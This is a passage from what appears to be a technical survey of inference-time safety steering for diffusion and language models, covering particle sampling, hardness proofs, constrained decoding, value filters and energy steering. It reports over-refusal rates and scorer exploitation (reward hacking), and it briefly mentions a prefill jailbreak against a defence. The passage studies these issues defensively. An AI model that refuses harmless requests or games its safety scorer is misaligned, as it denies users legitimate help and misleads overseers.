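| VASR | 0.132 | −0.205 | 0.541 |

TDS had the best reward but the worst FID and the least diversity, so ranking the samplers by reward alone would have been misleading. VASR was also up to 66 times faster than tree search for the same number of network evaluations, because its particles run in parallel. For text-to-image generation, Shekhar and colleagues switched to a version that replaces the extra copies with copies of the highest-scoring particle. This version, which they describe as deliberately biased, is a way to find one high-reward image and no longer samples from the composed distribution.

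SMC loses variety on text too. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) found that SMC raised the reward only by reducing the number of distinct four-token sequences among the finished particles. A run with K particles reliably gave one good response, or a few at most. A developer who needs K independent responses may therefore need K runs of K particles each.

### How many particles a language model needs

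Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, proved a bound on the error of SMC for language models. The error is the total variation distance between the sampler's output and the composed distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With N particles,

error ≤ √(H²·C·(D + 1)/N)

H is the number of steps, and C is the largest factor by which one step can raise the value function, which here is the average of exp(−λE) over continuations. D measures the error of the learned value function and is zero when that function is perfect. For a text generated in 10 blocks, with C = 2 and a perfect value function, the bound requires 20,000 particles to guarantee an error below 0.1. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound is only an upper limit on the error.

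However, Golowich and colleagues also proved that SMC can need on the order of √H particles even with a perfect value function. Another algorithm needs only one in that case. With an imperfect value function, any particle method that doesn't look ahead needs a number of particles that grows with H, if only slowly.

One test compared SMC with best-of-N on Math500, a set of mathematics problems. Best-of-N generates N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 32 and 100 runs per problem, SMC was more accurate on most problems. But a more accurate value function did not go with more correct answers, and often went with fewer. Sampling more closely from the composed distribution therefore doesn't guarantee better performance on the task.

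### Extra steps at each noise level

SMC discards particles that fit the target distribution poorly. Du and colleagues instead move each sample several times before lowering the noise. The summed scores are the score of the product of the separately noised distributions, and this product approaches the composed distribution as the noise falls to zero. With enough moves, the samples stay close to the product at each noise level.

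A Langevin step of size s moves the sample by (s²/2) times the combined score and adds noise with standard deviation s. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also gives the sample momentum, so it can travel further before the sampler draws new noise. Both methods leave a bias that depends on the step size. A Metropolis correction removes this bias by accepting or rejecting each proposed move, but the correction requires energy differences, and an ordinary diffusion model provides only scores. Du and colleagues therefore trained networks that define an energy, which doubled the memory and computation.

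In a two-dimensional test, ordinary sampling gave outputs with a mean log-likelihood of −6.47 under the correct product. Langevin steps raised it to 1.79 and Hamiltonian steps to 2.40. Giving ordinary sampling the same number of evaluations raised it only to −2.92. Hamiltonian steps also reduced the error in the samples' variance by two thirds, so the higher likelihood didn't come from crowding samples near a peak.

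They also guided an ImageNet model with a classifier trained on noisy images. Accuracy here is the share of images that a classifier assigns to the intended class.

| Sampler | FID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 30.46 | 18.6% |
| Langevin steps | 30.49 | 65.8% |
| Hamiltonian steps | 26.89 | 89.9% |
| Hamiltonian steps with Metropolis correction, energy-based network | 30.52 | 94.6% |

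This test used λ = 1, where ordinary guidance would already be correct with perfect networks and small enough steps. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from compensating for errors in the networks, and the two-dimensional test is better evidence that extra steps correct the error from adding scores. The more advanced samplers took up to five times as long as ordinary sampling, which is still much less computation than running dozens of particles. But they make local moves, so they may still sample separate safe regions in the wrong proportions.

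### Feynman–Kac correctors

Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, keep the ordinary guided step, although its drift is wrong, and correct the result by weighting the particles. The Feynman–Kac formula describes how a density changes when particles move, spread out and gain or lose weight. The guided step determines how the particles move and spread, and their weights grow or shrink at the rate needed to make up the remaining change in density.

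For classifier-free guidance, the logarithm of a particle's weight grows at the rate

(g_t²/2)·λ(λ − 1)·‖∇log p_t(x_t | label) − ∇log p_t(x_t)‖²

where g_t is the level of fresh noise. Guidance already computes both scores, so the correction needs no further network evaluations per particle. At λ = 1 the rate is zero, because guidance is then correct.

Bradley and Nakkiran's example shows how the correction works for larger λ. In this example, the labelled and unlabelled distributions have the same mean but different variances, so their scores differ more for particles further from the mean. These outer particles therefore gain weight, which restores the spread that guidance removed.

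A similar correction works for a separate safety energy. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes samplers that raise the energy's strength from zero at the start of sampling to its full value at the end. A gradient pushes the particles towards low energy, and each particle's weight corrects for the difference between the resulting distribution and the intended one.

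The clearest evidence of accuracy comes from a simulated cluster of 13 atoms, for which Skreta and colleagues had reference samples. They trained a model at a temperature of 2 and sampled at 0.8. Correctors reduced the error in the distances between atoms from 0.189 to 0.048 with one sampler and from 0.108 to 0.047 with another, but one of the second sampler's two energy errors rose from 6.49 to 7.02.

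For images, the researchers used Stable Diffusion XL with prompts asking for two objects in two different colours. Applied directly, the correctors made all the images in a batch nearly identical because the weights varied so much. They therefore ran 64 particles, kept one image and started again. In a "clipped" version, they divided the log weights by a constant and resampled during only part of the process. A batch of 1,024 particles then gave about 16 distinct images.

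| Method | Guidance scale | Particles per distinct image | ImageReward | Prompts followed (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 7.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Correctors, applied directly | 5.5 | 64 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Correctors, clipped | 5.5 | about 64 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The scores come from eight prompts with 16 images each, so the rise in GenEval from 0.16 to 0.27 is a difference of about 14 images out of 128. The correctors also used 64 times as much computation as the baseline. A fairer baseline would use that computation to generate 64 ordinary guided images and keep the best. The clipped version had the highest scores, but it no longer targets the composed distribution exactly.

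In a drug-design test, the correctors improved binding but reduced diversity. Skreta and colleagues multiplied two models to generate molecules that should bind to two proteins at once, with both exponents set to 2. Over 14 pairs of proteins, the mean product of the two binding scores rose from 68.1 to 75.5, where higher is better. Diversity fell from 0.882 to 0.808. The share of molecules that were valid, unique, drug-like and easy to make fell from 27.1% to 23.4%, but this drop may be due to chance because results varied widely between molecules and proteins.

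### Choosing a drift that keeps the weights stable

Many combinations of drift and weights lead to the same composed distribution, and some give much more even weights than others. Kim, Ahn and Chertkov (2026), in *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion*, looked for a good choice mathematically. They consider a product of several diffusion models with exponents β_k that add up to B. Their parameter λ sets how strongly the drift follows the combined score and has nothing to do with safety strength, so it appears as κ below. The log weight changes at the rate

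(ξ²/2)(κ − 1/B)·‖s‖² − (ξ²/4B)·Σ β_jβ_k‖s_j − s_k‖² + (ξ²/2)(κ − 1)·Σ β_k∇·s_k + constant

where s_k is the score of model k, s is the combined score Σβ_k s_k, and ξ is the noise level of the original models. The second term measures disagreement between the models, and the third depends on how each score spreads out around the particle. The constant is the same for every particle in standard diffusion models, so it cancels.

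Setting κ = 1/B cancels the first term, which can grow without limit far from the data. With a larger κ, that growth can give a few distant particles enormous weights. If all the exponents are positive, the disagreement term can only lower weights. Skreta and colleagues used κ = 1, which cancels the third term instead.

For classifier-free guidance, the exponents are 1 minus the guidance strength and the guidance strength itself. They add up to 1, so the two choices are the same and only the disagreement term remains. The new choice therefore matters when multiplying complete models or sharpening a single one, but not in ordinary guidance.

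Bounded weight rates do not guarantee accurate samples. In tests with a single model, values of κ near 1/B were often the most accurate. With a product of three Gaussian mixtures and fresh noise at each step, values between 1/B and 1 often did better. Kim and colleagues suggest that the third term matters more than they had assumed, and that a compromise between cancelling the first term and cancelling the third therefore works best. In one test with few particles, κ = 1/B without resampling had the lowest error on one measure, probably because resampling reduced variety among the particles.

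They also show that extra Langevin motion does not change the formula for the weight rate. As this motion grows without limit, the weights become equal and the samples exact, but the sampler needs ever smaller steps. Adding more Langevin motion improved the results in most of their experiments.

### What no efficient sampler can do

Better algorithms can't make the correction fast in every case. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves this, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

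The proof builds a base model whose outputs contain a random string s together with f(s), where f is a one-way function. Sampling from this model is easy because it can generate s first and then compute f(s). But if a developer fixes the value of f(s), the sampler has to find a matching s, which is hard because it requires inverting f. The proof encodes f(s) so that a network of reasonable size can compute the scores at every noise level, so the difficulty can't be explained by a badly trained model.

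The constraint in this proof is a noisy linear measurement, which is equivalent to a quadratic safety energy. For some base models, every algorithm needs more than polynomial time, so no polynomial number of SMC particles is always enough. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, sampling time is exponential in the number of measurements, and rejection sampling is close to the best general method.

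A single quadratic constraint can make a composed distribution too hard to sample efficiently. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) used a base model that sets each of d coordinates to +1 or −1 at random. The energy is proportional to (w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d)², where the w's are given whole numbers. It is zero only if the signs split the numbers into two groups with equal sums. For 3, 5 and 8, the signs +, + and − do this. Finding such a split is NP-hard in general, so an efficient sampler for this distribution would give efficient randomised algorithms for all NP problems, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

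The proof relies on exponentially large numbers, and the problem is easy when the numbers are small. Moitra and colleagues therefore do not rule out a sampler whose running time grows polynomially with the magnitude of the numbers, though they think one is unlikely to exist.

These worst-case results matter only if low-energy outputs are rare. If the base model is usually safe, rejection sampling needs few attempts, however complicated the safe set is. On prompts where the base model is almost never safe, a general sampler may have no good alternative to making an enormous number of attempts.

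### Energies that allow efficient sampling

Even when low-energy outputs are rare, some energies have enough structure for efficient exact sampling. If E(x) = b·x, a weighted sum of the coordinates, Moitra and colleagues show that the correct guided score is

−λb/α_t + ∇log p_t(x_t − λσ_t²b/α_t)

The sampler evaluates the original network at a shifted point and adds a constant, so each step takes the same amount of compute as before. The formula assumes exact scores, but a large λ may shift the input to places where the network had little training data.

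Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, extend this to energies that depend on only k combinations of the coordinates and are concave, meaning that −E is convex. They approximate −E with linear pieces, sample from the mixture of linear cases, and correct the difference by rejection. The number of pieces can reach (1 + 4LR)^k, where L is the steepest slope and R is the size of the region. For LR = 10, that is 1,681 pieces when k = 2 and about 116 million when k = 5. An energy that falls increasingly fast away from an unsafe value can qualify, but one that pulls outputs towards a chosen value, such as (x − a)², does not.

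Changing the target also avoids the hardness results. Moitra and colleagues consider measuring closeness to the base model by how far outputs move instead of by KL. The best strategy is then to draw an output x from the base model and replace it with the y that minimises E(y) plus a penalty on the squared distance from x. This is efficient for any convex energy, including the quadratic one that is intractable under KL.

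The result can be very different from the composed distribution. In their one-dimensional example, the base model has two equal clusters centred on −2 and 2, and the energy is lowest at 2. The composed distribution keeps both clusters but has only 11% of the samples in the left one. The alternative moves the whole left cluster to around 0, where the base model's density is about 3% of its peak. In an image or language model, outputs from such a region might have low energy but make little sense.

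## What happens when the safety energy acts on a language model token by token?

Rejection sampling and particle methods generate several texts for every one they return. Many language-model systems instead generate a single text and show each token as soon as the model chooses it. A safety method for such a system can only adjust the probabilities of the next token, so it has to predict how safe the rest of the text will be.

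### The correct next-token probabilities

A safety energy applies to a finished text and generally has no fixed share for each token. The words "bleach and ammonia" may lead into a warning or into instructions, and an answer can become harmful in its last sentence. As in diffusion models, the sampler therefore needs the average of exp(−λE) over the base model's completions. For an unfinished text, or prefix, this is

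h(prefix) = 𝔼[exp(−λE(x)) | prefix]

The composed distribution gives all texts that start with the prefix a total probability of p(prefix)·h(prefix)/Z. Dividing the total for the prefix plus one token by the total for the prefix alone gives

q(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix)·h(prefix + token) / h(prefix)

Multiplying these probabilities over a whole text cancels every h except the first, which is Z, and the last, which is exp(−λE(x)), so the product is the composed distribution. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) derives the same rule for rewards using a "soft value function", which here equals (log h)/λ.

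*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that every distribution over texts has next-token probabilities, so working token by token loses nothing in principle. But h is hard to compute, so developers usually train a second network to estimate it or something close to it.

With a hard rule, h(prefix) is the probability that a completion of the prefix will be safe. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) discusses the equivalent for code, the probability that a completion of the prefix will be a valid program.

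### Blocking unsafe tokens as they appear

The simplest method ignores h. It blocks each token that would make the text so far unsafe and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens, and the first is A or B with equal probability. Only 1% of the continuations of A are safe, while all continuations of B are safe. Neither A nor B is unsafe by itself, so blocking starts only at the second token.

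| | Base model | Blocking | Exact conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then a safe token | 0.5% | 50% | 1.0% |
| A, then an unsafe token | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| B, then a safe token | 50% | 50% | 99.0% |

Blocking and exact conditioning both return only safe texts, but blocking makes the rare safe continuations of A about 50 times too common. The KL divergence from the base model is 2.30 nats for blocking and 0.68 for exact conditioning.

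*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general formula for blocking, which assigns a valid text x the probability p(x)/(a₁·a₂·…), where a_t is the share of next-token probability that remains allowed at step t. Exact conditioning instead divides every valid text's probability by the same number, P(S). Blocking therefore gives the largest boost to the texts along which the model was most likely to choose a blocked token.

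*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) shows the effect with random strings of three binary digits that must contain exactly one 1. Each of the three valid strings should have probability one third. Blocking gives 100 a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, because it picks the first digit without counting how many valid strings could follow each choice. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) corrects this bias with extra computation, much as particle weights do in sequential Monte Carlo.

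This distortion can reduce quality as well as variety. If a model has begun "Sure, here is how to" in reply to a dangerous request, blocking forces it into continuations it would otherwise almost never write. In code generation, *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* describes programs that repeat themselves endlessly, more often with smaller models, and attributes this to the distorted distribution.

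Blocking can also improve answers. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that, with the same prompt and the same reasoning, restricting the final answer to a required format generally improved it, because probability moved from invalid answers to valid ones. A safety rule may not bring the same gain, because it may also remove correct and useful answers, whereas a format rule removes only answers that would have counted as failures.

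### Experts and anti-experts

Early methods for making text less toxic already tried to account for how the text would continue. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to FUDGE and GeDi, both published in 2021. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have the desired property, then multiplies each token's probability by that prediction. If the classifier is perfect, this is exactly the correct reweighting for a hard rule, by Bayes' rule. In the two-token example, it would give A its correct probability of 1%. GeDi trains separate networks for desired and undesired text and combines their outputs into a score for each prefix.

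Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used complete language models as the scorers. They trained a small "expert" on non-toxic text and a small "anti-expert" on toxic text, and combined both with the base model as a product of experts. Each token's weight is

p(token)·(p⁺(token)/p⁻(token))^λ

where p⁺ is the expert's probability and p⁻ the anti-expert's. The method needs only the base model's output probabilities, so Liu and colleagues could apply small experts to the much larger GPT-3. It outperformed earlier methods in both automatic and human evaluations.

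The logarithm of p⁺/p⁻ for a whole text is a sum of token terms, so in this case the energy does split by token. Rescaling after every token still doesn't produce the composed distribution, because a token's correct weight also includes the average effect of later terms. In the two-token example, this rescaling would leave A at 50% if the expert and anti-expert disagreed only about the second token.

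Detoxifying a model token by token can also make it worse at predicting harmless text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) measured perplexity on tweets after detoxification, which is straightforward for token-by-token methods because they normalise every step and don't need Z. With PPLM, which shifts a model's hidden states along a classifier's gradient, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

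Stronger detoxification increased the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on white-aligned English. The ratio eventually exceeded 400, so the steered model assigned almost no probability to harmless text in the dialect. The covariance identity predicts this loss if a toxicity scorer assigns higher energy to dialect and identity terms than to other harmless text.

Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) build on this approach in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, but try to limit the damage by intervening less often. They train the smallest model in a family as the safety expert for the larger ones. At each token they measure how much the expert and the base model disagree and add this to a decaying running total. Only when the total passes a threshold do they replace the base model's probabilities with a weighted average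 of the two models'. The expert's weight is 0.9 if the base model rated the prompt as high-risk, and 0.1 otherwise. They report a better balance of safety and usefulness than earlier decoding methods achieved.

### Controlled decoding

Mudgal and colleagues connected these methods to reinforcement learning. They define the value of a prefix, V(prefix), as the expected reward of the finished text if the base model writes the rest. Controlled decoding then samples each token with a probability proportional to

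p(token | prefix)·exp(λV(prefix + token))

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* proves that multiplying each next token's base probability by exp(λV) is the best way to trade expected reward against KL one token at a time, assuming that the unsteered base model writes everything afterwards. Here V is the average reward of the base model's completions. Sampling from the composed distribution requires a different weight, h, which is the average of exp(λr) over the same completions, where r is the reward of each one. The two weights are equal only if all of a prefix's completions have the same reward. Otherwise exp(λV) is smaller than h, so controlled decoding gives too little weight to prefixes whose completions vary in reward.

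In the two-token example, let the reward be 1 for a safe text and 0 for an unsafe one. The values are then 0.01 for A and 1 for B, and the first token is A with these probabilities:

| λ | Composed distribution | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.2% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.99% | 0.005% |

At low strength, controlled decoding and blocking are almost the same. At λ = 10, controlled decoding makes A about 200 times too rare, while blocking makes it 50 times too common.

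Developers can train the value function by having the base model finish many texts and training a network to predict each text's reward from its prefixes. Alternatively, since a prefix's value is the average of the values one token later, they can train the network to match that average, which works even on texts that the base model did not write.

Mudgal and colleagues tested both methods on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using a reward that combined helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger PaLM 2 model compared the answers with the base model's. Token-by-token control brought little improvement. Drawing several continuations of up to 32 tokens and keeping the one with the highest value worked much better, and longer continuations generally gave a better trade-off. Neither method matched best-of-n, which chooses among complete answers.

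The value network's errors may explain some of this. When Mudgal and colleagues used it to pick the better of two complete answers, it was right about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it had learned from. A single token usually changes the expected outcome very little, so errors of this size could easily hide the difference between two tokens. Mudgal and colleagues used KL as a stand-in for lost capability and didn't test capability directly.

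### A threshold on the value

Controlled decoding changes the probability of nearly every token, including tokens in answers that would have been safe anyway. Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding to avoid these false interventions. Its value function is the probability that the base model will finish the text safely. The filter removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens unchanged.

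In practice, the sampler draws one token from the base model and accepts it if its estimated value is at least c. If not, it draws 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the highest value.

Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on false interventions. If the value function is exact, the share of safe outputs that the filter would change is at most

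c/(1 − c) × mean of (1 − s)/s

where s is the base model's probability of a safe output on a prompt, and the mean is over the prompts that produced safe outputs. This mean cannot exceed the overall ratio of unsafe to safe outputs. If 90% of outputs are safe and c = 0.1, the limit is (0.1/0.9) × (0.1/0.9), or 1.2%.

The proof tracks the odds that an unfinished output will turn out unsafe, (1 − V)/V. If every prompt has a 90% chance of a safe output, these odds start at 1/9 and must rise above 9, an 81-fold increase, before the value V falls below 0.1. Among outputs that end safely, the expected odds after the next token always equal the current odds. A non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 81 chance of ever growing 81-fold.

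This limit is an average over prompts, and interventions can be much more common on some of them. At c = 0.1, the limit is 11% for a prompt that the base model answers safely half the time and 0.1% for one that it answers safely 99% of the time. The limit therefore protects harmless answers to borderline questions the least.

The false-intervention rate also doesn't measure the outputs that replace unsafe ones. In the two-token example, a threshold of 0.1 removes A entirely, which changes 1% of the safe outputs and gives a KL of 0.69 nats, almost the minimum. A threshold of 0.005 changes no safe outputs, but it keeps A at 50% and has the same KL as blocking, 2.30 nats. A developer who only minimised false interventions would therefore choose 0.005, even though it distorts the distribution more.

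With an exact value function, the filter would never produce an unsafe output at any threshold above zero, provided that at least one first token passes. A finished unsafe text has a value of 0, so the filter would reject the token that completes it. Some other token would always pass, because a prefix's value is the average of its continuations' values. Unsafe outputs in practice must therefore come from errors in the estimated values or from steps where no candidate passed.

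### Calibrating the filter

In Einbinder and colleagues' tests, the learned value function was a small network that estimated the probability of a safe ending from the base model's hidden states. It ranked safe and unsafe outputs well, but its probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so the formula for false interventions no longer holds.

Calibration restores a limit on how many safe outputs are changed, without requiring accurate probabilities. The developer collects base-model outputs that a judge labelled safe and records the lowest estimated value along each one. An output needs intervention only if this minimum is below the threshold c. The developer chooses the highest c that would change no more than a share α of the safe outputs, with a small correction for the size of the collection. With 790 safe outputs and α = 5%, for example, the threshold may change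 at most 38 of them.

The expected false-intervention rate for new safe outputs from the same distribution of prompts is then at most α, however poor the value function is. With a poor value function, the developer has to accept a lower threshold and less safety. Einbinder and colleagues measured rates close to α on all three datasets they tested. The guarantee doesn't extend to a new kind of prompt, such as technical questions after calibration on casual conversation.

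A threshold also limits the effect of some errors in the value function. If the estimates are off by up to 0.1, controlled decoding at λ = 10 can move as much as 46% of the next token's probability to the wrong tokens. An error changes the filter's output only if it moves a token's estimated value across the threshold c, though many tokens may cross at once if their values are close to c.

### How much safety the filter gained

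On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts about harmful subjects, value-filtered decoding raised the share of harmless answers from 0.76 to 0.935, while controlled decoding reached only 0.795. The settings favoured the filter, however. The filter ran at α = 0.85, which Einbinder and colleagues advise against because it preserves so little of the base model's behaviour. At that setting, only 11.6% of answers stayed unchanged in their tests. Controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths tested.

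The trade-off is clearer on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The base model's answers were harmless 84% of the time.

| Limit on false interventions, α | Harmless | Helpful | Unchanged answers | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
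| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

At α = 0.05 the filter did not measurably improve safety, although it changed about 17% of answers. False interventions can account for only about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so most of the changed answers must have been unsafe to begin with, and their replacements were often unsafe too. Some interventions made safe answers unsafe. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' examples, the base model answered a question about Molotov cocktails by suggesting the history of the term, while the filtered answer began to describe what a Molotov cocktail contains.

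The fall in helpfulness from 50% to 42% is hard to interpret. The judge counted any answer that did what the user asked, even instructions for a crime, as helpful and a safe alternative as unhelpful, so some of the fall is the intended effect of the filter. Some could also be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of 3.5 points.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the data that trained the value function and judged the final answers. The filter could therefore score well by matching this model's errors, and no independent judge was there to detect them. Einbinder and colleagues agreed with the judge's safety labels on 256 of 280 sampled answers, after adjusting its instructions to improve agreement. Under those instructions, any answer that contains a slur is unsafe, even if it quotes the word to explain why it is offensive. A filter trained on such labels would suppress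 some legitimate teaching material, much as early detoxification suppressed harmless mentions of minorities.

The filter's clearest advantage over the other steering methods was that its answers stayed closer to the base model's. The other methods changed every answer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, the filter balanced safety and helpfulness no better than they did.

### Giving false refusals a high energy

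The methods described so far penalise unsafe text but do nothing specific to preserve harmless answers. *Energy-Driven Steering* (Jiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an energy that is high for two kinds of failure, answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, and low for helpful answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones.

This energy applies to the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token. At each token and in several layers, Jiang and colleagues replace the hidden state u with

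u − η∇E(u)

where η is the step size. The step moves the state towards lower energy, which makes some tokens more probable and others less so. It does not multiply the output distribution by a known factor, so the result is not a composed distribution and there is no exact target against which to check the sampler.

They measured how often models answered harmless requests that look dangerous (OR-Bench Hard) and how often they complied with harmful ones, along with their scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and MATH (competition math problems). Each entry gives the percentage before and after steering.

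| Model | Answers to harmless requests | Compliance with harmful requests | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 → 78.4 | 1.6 → 2.5 | 47.6 → 47.6 | 14.6 → 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 82.6 | 10.7 → 9.4 | 68.1 → 68.1 | 31.8 → 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 → 80.6 | 28.3 → 23.9 | 72.8 → 72.8 | 54.8 → 54.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.1 → 84.8 | 20.1 → 18.9 | 76.1 → 76.1 | 56.0 → 56.0 |

False refusals became much rarer in the Llama models, with little change in safety. A plain safety instruction in the prompt made them more common in Llama 3.1. It lowered compliance with harmful requests to 2.3%, but it also lowered the rate of answering harmless ones to 41.0% and the MATH score to 27.2%.

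The nearly identical capability scores suggest that steering hardly affected performance on these tests. Jiang and colleagues explain that ordinary questions already lie in flat, low-energy regions, where the gradient is close to zero. These tests don't measure capability on difficult technical questions about sensitive subjects, where the gradient would be larger. OR-Bench Hard has questions closer to these, but it measures whether the model answered, not whether the answer was correct.

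### Text that does not grow from left to right

Diffusion language models fill in or revise many positions of a text over a series of steps. At each step, the network predicts a distribution over tokens for every position. Suppose that the finished text will be unsafe with probability π, given its current state. The base model's prediction is then a mixture of a safe and an unsafe prediction with weights 1 − π and π. Rearranging gives

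safe prediction = base prediction + π/(1 − π) × (base prediction − unsafe prediction)

This is exact for each position on its own, but a sampler that fills several positions in the same step can still combine tokens that are harmful only together.

The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD) implements this formula. It uses 500 to 1,000 unsafe reference texts to estimate the unsafe prediction, and replaces the odds π/(1 − π) with an approximation that the developer tunes. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) notes that this approximation removes the theoretical guarantee of safety. The paper's method, SADDER, applies the correction only at positions where the network's hidden state is closer to the average for harmful answers than to the average for safe ones.

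Yusuf and colleagues prove that each corrected position has an exact target distribution if the strength of the correction there equals the odds that the position is unsafe. If every position uses the same measure of unsafety, these targets agree with one distribution over whole texts. If each position has a separate decision, they generally don't agree with one, so SADDER, like left-to-right methods, has difficulty turning local corrections into a global distribution.

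The test used LLaDA-8B-Base and 600 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to produce unsafe text. Perplexity is measured with GPT-2, an older language model. CSD, a rival method, shifts hidden states away from harmful answers and then rewrites risky positions.

| Method | Unsafe outputs | Perplexity, harmful prompts | Perplexity, harmless prompts | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
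| No steering | 38.6% | 21.1 | 17.5 | 32 |
| SAD at every position | 32.4% | 29.3 | 30.0 | 32 |
| SADDER | 29.4% | 42.1 | 18.4 | 32 |
| CSD | 22.4% | 225 | 21.6 | 62 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% | 20.5 | 19.5 | 256 |

Correcting only selected positions preserved fluency on harmless prompts much better than correcting every position. On harmful prompts, SADDER's text was less fluent than SAD's, and CSD's perplexity of 225 suggests that many of its safer outputs were close to incoherent. Drawing eight texts and keeping the safest produced the fewest unsafe outputs with little loss of fluency, but used eight times as many network evaluations as SADDER.

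SADDER's advantage over SAD does not hold for every model. On Dream-7B-Base and the smaller model Duo, applying SAD at every position gave fewer unsafe outputs than SADDER, although SADDER's harmless texts stayed closer to human-written references.

SADDER can also reduce false refusals, though partly by weakening safety. Dream-7B-Instruct refused 55.5% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution. A version of SADDER that corrects every position in the first few steps lowered this to 17.9%. On matched prompts that the model should refuse, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 6.9%.

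Two safety judges disagreed about a defence called DiffuGuard. When attackers gave Dream-7B-Instruct partly written harmful answers to complete, one judge counted 33.3% of the defended outputs as successful attacks, and the other rated 84.0% as unsafe. The outputs had a perplexity of 537, and incoherent text probably contributed to the disagreement, since a text can fail to help an attacker and still contain unsafe material.

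### Reasoning and coding

Evidence on reasoning is limited. Jiang and colleagues' MATH results come from models released between 2023 and 2025, the best of which solved 56% of the problems. Shen and colleagues' tests included GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and used models from the same period. Einbinder and colleagues used a 2026 model, Gemma 4 E4B, but measured neither reasoning nor coding. None of these studies, including the one on SADDER, reports a coding test among its main results.

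Results on short answers may not hold for long ones, because a token-by-token method has more chances to make a mistake in a long answer. If a filter wrongly blocked one harmless token in 10,000, independently each time, it would affect about 5% of 500-token answers but 63% of 10,000-token ones. One changed token may do little harm in conversation, but it can break a program or send a proof in the wrong direction. Calibrating per answer, as Einbinder and colleagues do, keeps the share of affected answers from growing with length only if the calibration set contains answers of similar length and kind.

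## Can a sampler exploit the scorer when the generator is fixed?

Most of the losses described so far would occur even if the scorer made no mistakes. Real scorers do make mistakes, and steering can make them more common. A frozen generator can't learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses, as it can when a developer trains it against the scorer. But a sampler that favours low energy also favours outputs that the scorer wrongly assigns low energy. Scorer exploitation, which many papers call reward hacking, occurs when such errors improve the safety score without the outputs becoming safer.

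### An example with three kinds of output

Suppose 94.9% of a base model's outputs are acceptable and have energy 0. Another 5% are harmful, and the scorer detects them and gives them energy 3. The last 0.1% are also harmful, but the scorer wrongly rates them as unusually safe and gives them energy −5. The table shows the total share of harmful outputs under exact composition. The last column shows that share if the wrongly rated outputs have energy 0 instead.

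| λ | Mean energy | Harmful outputs | Harmful outputs, mistaken energy set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | −0.03 | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 1 | −0.67 | 13.7% | 0.4% |
| 2 | −4.79 | 95.9% | 0.1% |

At small λ, composition removes most of the detected harm. But it also multiplies the weight of each harmful output that the scorer wrongly rates as safe by exp(5λ), which is 148 at λ = 1. Total harm therefore falls to a minimum of 2.3% near λ = 0.43 and then rises. The mean energy can't be used to detect this rise, because under exact composition it always keeps falling as λ increases. A better sampler would not help, because the composed distribution itself contains the harm.

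### An energy that stops at "safe enough"

If the last energy is set to 0, the scorer still fails to detect this kind of harm, but it no longer rates it better than acceptable outputs. The share of mistaken outputs can then rise only from 0.1% to 0.105%, however large λ becomes.

The same protection applies whenever no output has an energy below 0. Composition then multiplies an output's probability by at most 1/Z, and Z is at least the base model's probability of producing an output with energy exactly 0. A developer can give any scorer such a floor by raising all energies below a chosen level to that level. This also preserves capability, because outputs at the floor keep their relative odds.

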